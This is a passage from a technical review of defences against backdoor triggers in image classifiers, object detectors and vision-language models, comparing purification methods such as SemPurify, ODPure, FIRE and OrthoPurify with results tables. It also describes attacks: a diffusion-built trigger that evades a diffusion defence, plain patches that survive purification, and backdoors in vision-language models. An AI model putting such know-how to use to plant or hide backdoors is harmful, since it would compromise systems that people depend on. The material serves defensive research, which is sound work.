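SampDetox makes a similar compromise, applying light noise everywhere and heavy noise wherever a structural similarity comparison suggests a conspicuous trigger. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Imagenette, light noise wasn't enough to remove a noise overlay. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, and only 1.9% of the triggered images got their true label. With ordinary patches, the defence recovered the true label for 84.4% of triggered images.

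### Restoring the image from a description

SemPurify, Yu and colleagues' own defence, published in October 2026, damages the image on purpose and then uses a description of the original to repair it. It works in three stages:

1. An image-tagging model describes the input in two ways. It produces a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a set of numbers that capture finer visual features.
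2. The defence blurs the image, or applies another simple transformation, to break up the trigger.
3. Stable Diffusion restores the blurred image, guided by its remaining structure, the tags and the numerical features.

The description helps because the attacker hasn't tampered with the tagging model. In one example, a patch made the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog. The tags for the triggered picture still included "church" and "spire", and none related to dogs.

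Yu and colleagues compared six defences on five attacks: two patches, two overlays on the whole image and a warp. The table gives the averages for five of the defences. ZIP, like SemPurify, transforms the image and restores it with a diffusion model, but it doesn't use the description.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean, recovered | Road signs: clean, recovered | Imagenette: clean, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
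| None | 89.4%, 10.1% | 98.1%, 5.9% | 86.2%, 18.8% |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3%, 43.5% | 51.4%, 44.7% | 77.8%, 58.5% |
| BDMAE | 88.3%, 45.9% | 97.3%, 65.7% | 80.7%, 44.8% |
| ZIP | 75.7%, 71.7% | 81.3%, 75.3% | 81.3%, 78.8% |
| SampDetox | 78.1%, 74.5% | 51.9%, 47.0% | 85.7%, 59.1% |
| SemPurify | 86.3%, 85.0% | 90.8%, 85.8% | 83.7%, 82.6% |

SemPurify recovered the most labels on every dataset, and nearly all of its advantage over BDMAE comes from triggers without a definite location. With the cartoon over CIFAR-10 images, BDMAE failed almost completely, while SemPurify recovered 83.2% of the labels. With an ordinary 2 by 2 patch, the two methods recovered equally many. On road signs with that patch, BDMAE had 97.5% clean accuracy and 97.7% recovered accuracy, compared with 93.4% and 92.8% for SemPurify.

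SemPurify's main weakness is its average accuracy loss of 7.3 points on clean road signs. Because of this loss, about 8% of images must be triggered for SemPurify to break even, compared with about 1% for BDMAE. For the warp trigger, the loss on clean signs was 16.5 points, and SemPurify recovered about 77% of labels, no more than BDMAE. Road signs differ in small details such as digits, which a tag like "traffic sign" would not help restore.

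An experiment on Imagenette separates the two parts of the description. With a cartoon trigger, restoration from tags alone gave 56.8% clean accuracy, from numerical features alone 73.4%, and from both 79.4%. So the features carry most of the useful information and the tags add some. For the warp, the features alone did better than the combination, at 82.7% recovered accuracy against 76.9%. (The main comparison gives 82.3% for the combination on the same attack, so at least part of that gap may come from differences between runs.)

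SemPurify takes 0.51 seconds per Imagenette image on a data-centre graphics card, about two and a half times as long as BDMAE, and needs nearly 13 times as much memory.

### A trigger that survives diffusion

An attacker can also build the trigger with a diffusion model. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on developers who enlarge a small dataset with generated images. Their attack alters the generator's internal representation partway through denoising, and the remaining steps make the change hard to see. Twenty people who knew what to look for picked out the poisoned image from groups of five no more often than chance.

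DataElixir, the diffusion defence that regenerates only suspicious images, reduced this attack's success rate only from 98.27% to 78.28% on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 100 original images per class. On a similar subset of faces, the rate fell from 97.56% to 81.50%. This is probably because a diffusion model produced the trigger, so another diffusion model would not treat it as noise.

The paper classes DataElixir among defences that clean training data, so it probably did not test correction at inference time. It also doesn't report how many images regained their true label. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a trigger will always fall outside the distribution a generative model has learned.

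### Voting over many damaged copies

Object detectors are harder to protect than classifiers because each image has many objects, and the defence has to preserve the position and label of each one. A backdoor can make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that don't exist.

*ODPure*, from September 2026, describes a defence that uses many transformations instead of choosing one. It damages copies of the image in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog and compression, at three strengths each. A diffusion-based model restores the 45 copies, and the detector runs on all of them. The defence then groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position, discards any group with fewer than ten boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group.

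The vote works if real objects appear in most of the copies while the trigger's effects vary from copy to copy. In one test of an attack that hides objects, moderate defocus blur alone cut attack success from 99.9% to 34.5%. Changing the contrast hardly affected it, so a defender who relied on that alone would have had almost no protection.

The standard measure for detectors is mean average precision, which reflects how well they identify and locate objects. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, a mislabelling attack with a chessboard trigger cut the YOLO detector's score from 52.8% to 0.4%. The defence restored it to 52.0% and reduced attack success from 94.6% to 1.5%. ZIP reduced attack success to 2.8%, but its precision was only 30.6%. Across both detectors and both datasets, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks that invent objects to 0%, but attacks that hide objects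 still succeeded 19% to 28% of the time. The main results give only one precision score after the defence for each attack, so it is hard to tell how much precision the defence loses on clean images.

A plain white patch was much harder to remove than the chessboard. Attacks using it still succeeded between 24% and 73% of the time after purification, depending on the detector and the type of attack. *ODPure* reports a reduction in attack success of over 60% in its main text, but the largest relative reduction in its detailed results is about 56%. A uniform patch has no fine texture for noise or blur to break up, and the restoration model may reconstruct what remains as part of the scene. This is a problem for the method because a plain square is about the simplest trigger an attacker could use and one of the easiest to cover with a mask.

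Each image takes about 15 seconds to process, almost all of it spent on restoration. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 200 metres in that time. *ODPure* suggests using the method for offline audits and cloud checks, and proposes faster diffusion models to make it usable on board vehicles.

### Correcting the features instead of the pixels

A defender with access to the network's internals can correct its internal features instead of the pixels. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, February 2026) introduced FIRE, a method based on the observation that a trigger tends to shift these features in the same direction whatever the image shows. If the defender can estimate that shift, subtracting it should undo the trigger's effect.

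Write h(x) for the features of image x after some layer. Given pairs of images with and without the trigger, the estimated shift is

d = average of (h(triggered image) − h(clean image))

and the corrected features are h(x) − d. Suppose a layer has only two features. Clean images average (2, 1) and triggered images (2, 5), so d is (0, 4). A triggered image with features (3, 6) becomes (3, 2), and the rest of the network runs on those values.

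With 100 such pairs, correction at the best layer came within one point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 tests. The best layer depends on the attack. For a warping trigger on CIFAR-10, correction recovered 13.3% of the labels after the first layer and 89.7% in the middle of the network. For a trigger pattern that differs in every image, correction worked well only at the last of the five positions. These results make sense if early features represent the trigger's appearance and later ones represent its effect on the label.

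A real defender has no such pairs. FIRE therefore relies on a detector that passes it suspicious images, and estimates the shift from two comparisons: between those images and a small clean set, and between each suspicious image and a slightly blurred and recoloured copy of itself. The estimate improves as more images arrive. The table gives recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18-type network:

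| Trigger | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FIRE, first image | FIRE, tenth image | FIRE, known pairs and best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 67.4% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| Blend over the whole image | 33.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 64.0% | 93.0% |
| Warp | 65.6% | 33.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% | 89.7% |
| Different in each image | 62.4% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 72.1% | 88.1% |

FIRE did worse than both alternatives on the first image, which matters if one successful attack is enough, but by the tenth image it did better than both on all four triggers. Ahlers and colleagues also tested a version that used ShrinkPad to produce the altered copies. It matched ShrinkPad on the first image and then improved for six of the seven attacks they tested.

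The comparison with ZIP needs some caution because ZIP recovered 27.2% of the labels for a patch on CIFAR-10 here but 82.1% in Yu and colleagues' tests. The networks and patches differed, but a gap that large suggests the settings in one of the tests didn't suit ZIP. The difference in speed is clearer, with FIRE taking 11 to 27 milliseconds per image and ZIP about 1.4 seconds or more.

FIRE's effect on clean images is unknown, because Ahlers and colleagues never report clean accuracy with the defence on. There is reason to expect it to be bad, because the procedure corrects one layer after another and returns the first label that differs from the model's original answer. This can help with triggered images, which the model usually misclassifies, but if the detector flags a clean image by mistake, the original answer is usually right and any change makes it wrong. When a fifth of the flagged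 images were clean, recovered accuracy at the tenth image fell by an average of 4.3 points, but that figure does not measure accuracy on the clean images.

### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can carry the same kinds of backdoor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* that defences at inference time add computation to every query and leave the backdoor in the weights. Their method, OrthoPurify, also looks for a direction that belongs to the backdoor, but removes it from the weights, which only has to be done once.

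The defender fine-tunes the original public model for a few steps on a small clean set and compares the resulting change in weights with the change in the suspect model. In six attacks on one model, most of the suspect model's main directions of change lay within 30 degrees of a direction from the clean fine-tuning, while one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing such outlying directions brought attack success close to zero and largely preserved performance on clean inputs.

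This repairs the model rather than correcting the input, and the defender needs the original weights as well as the suspect ones.
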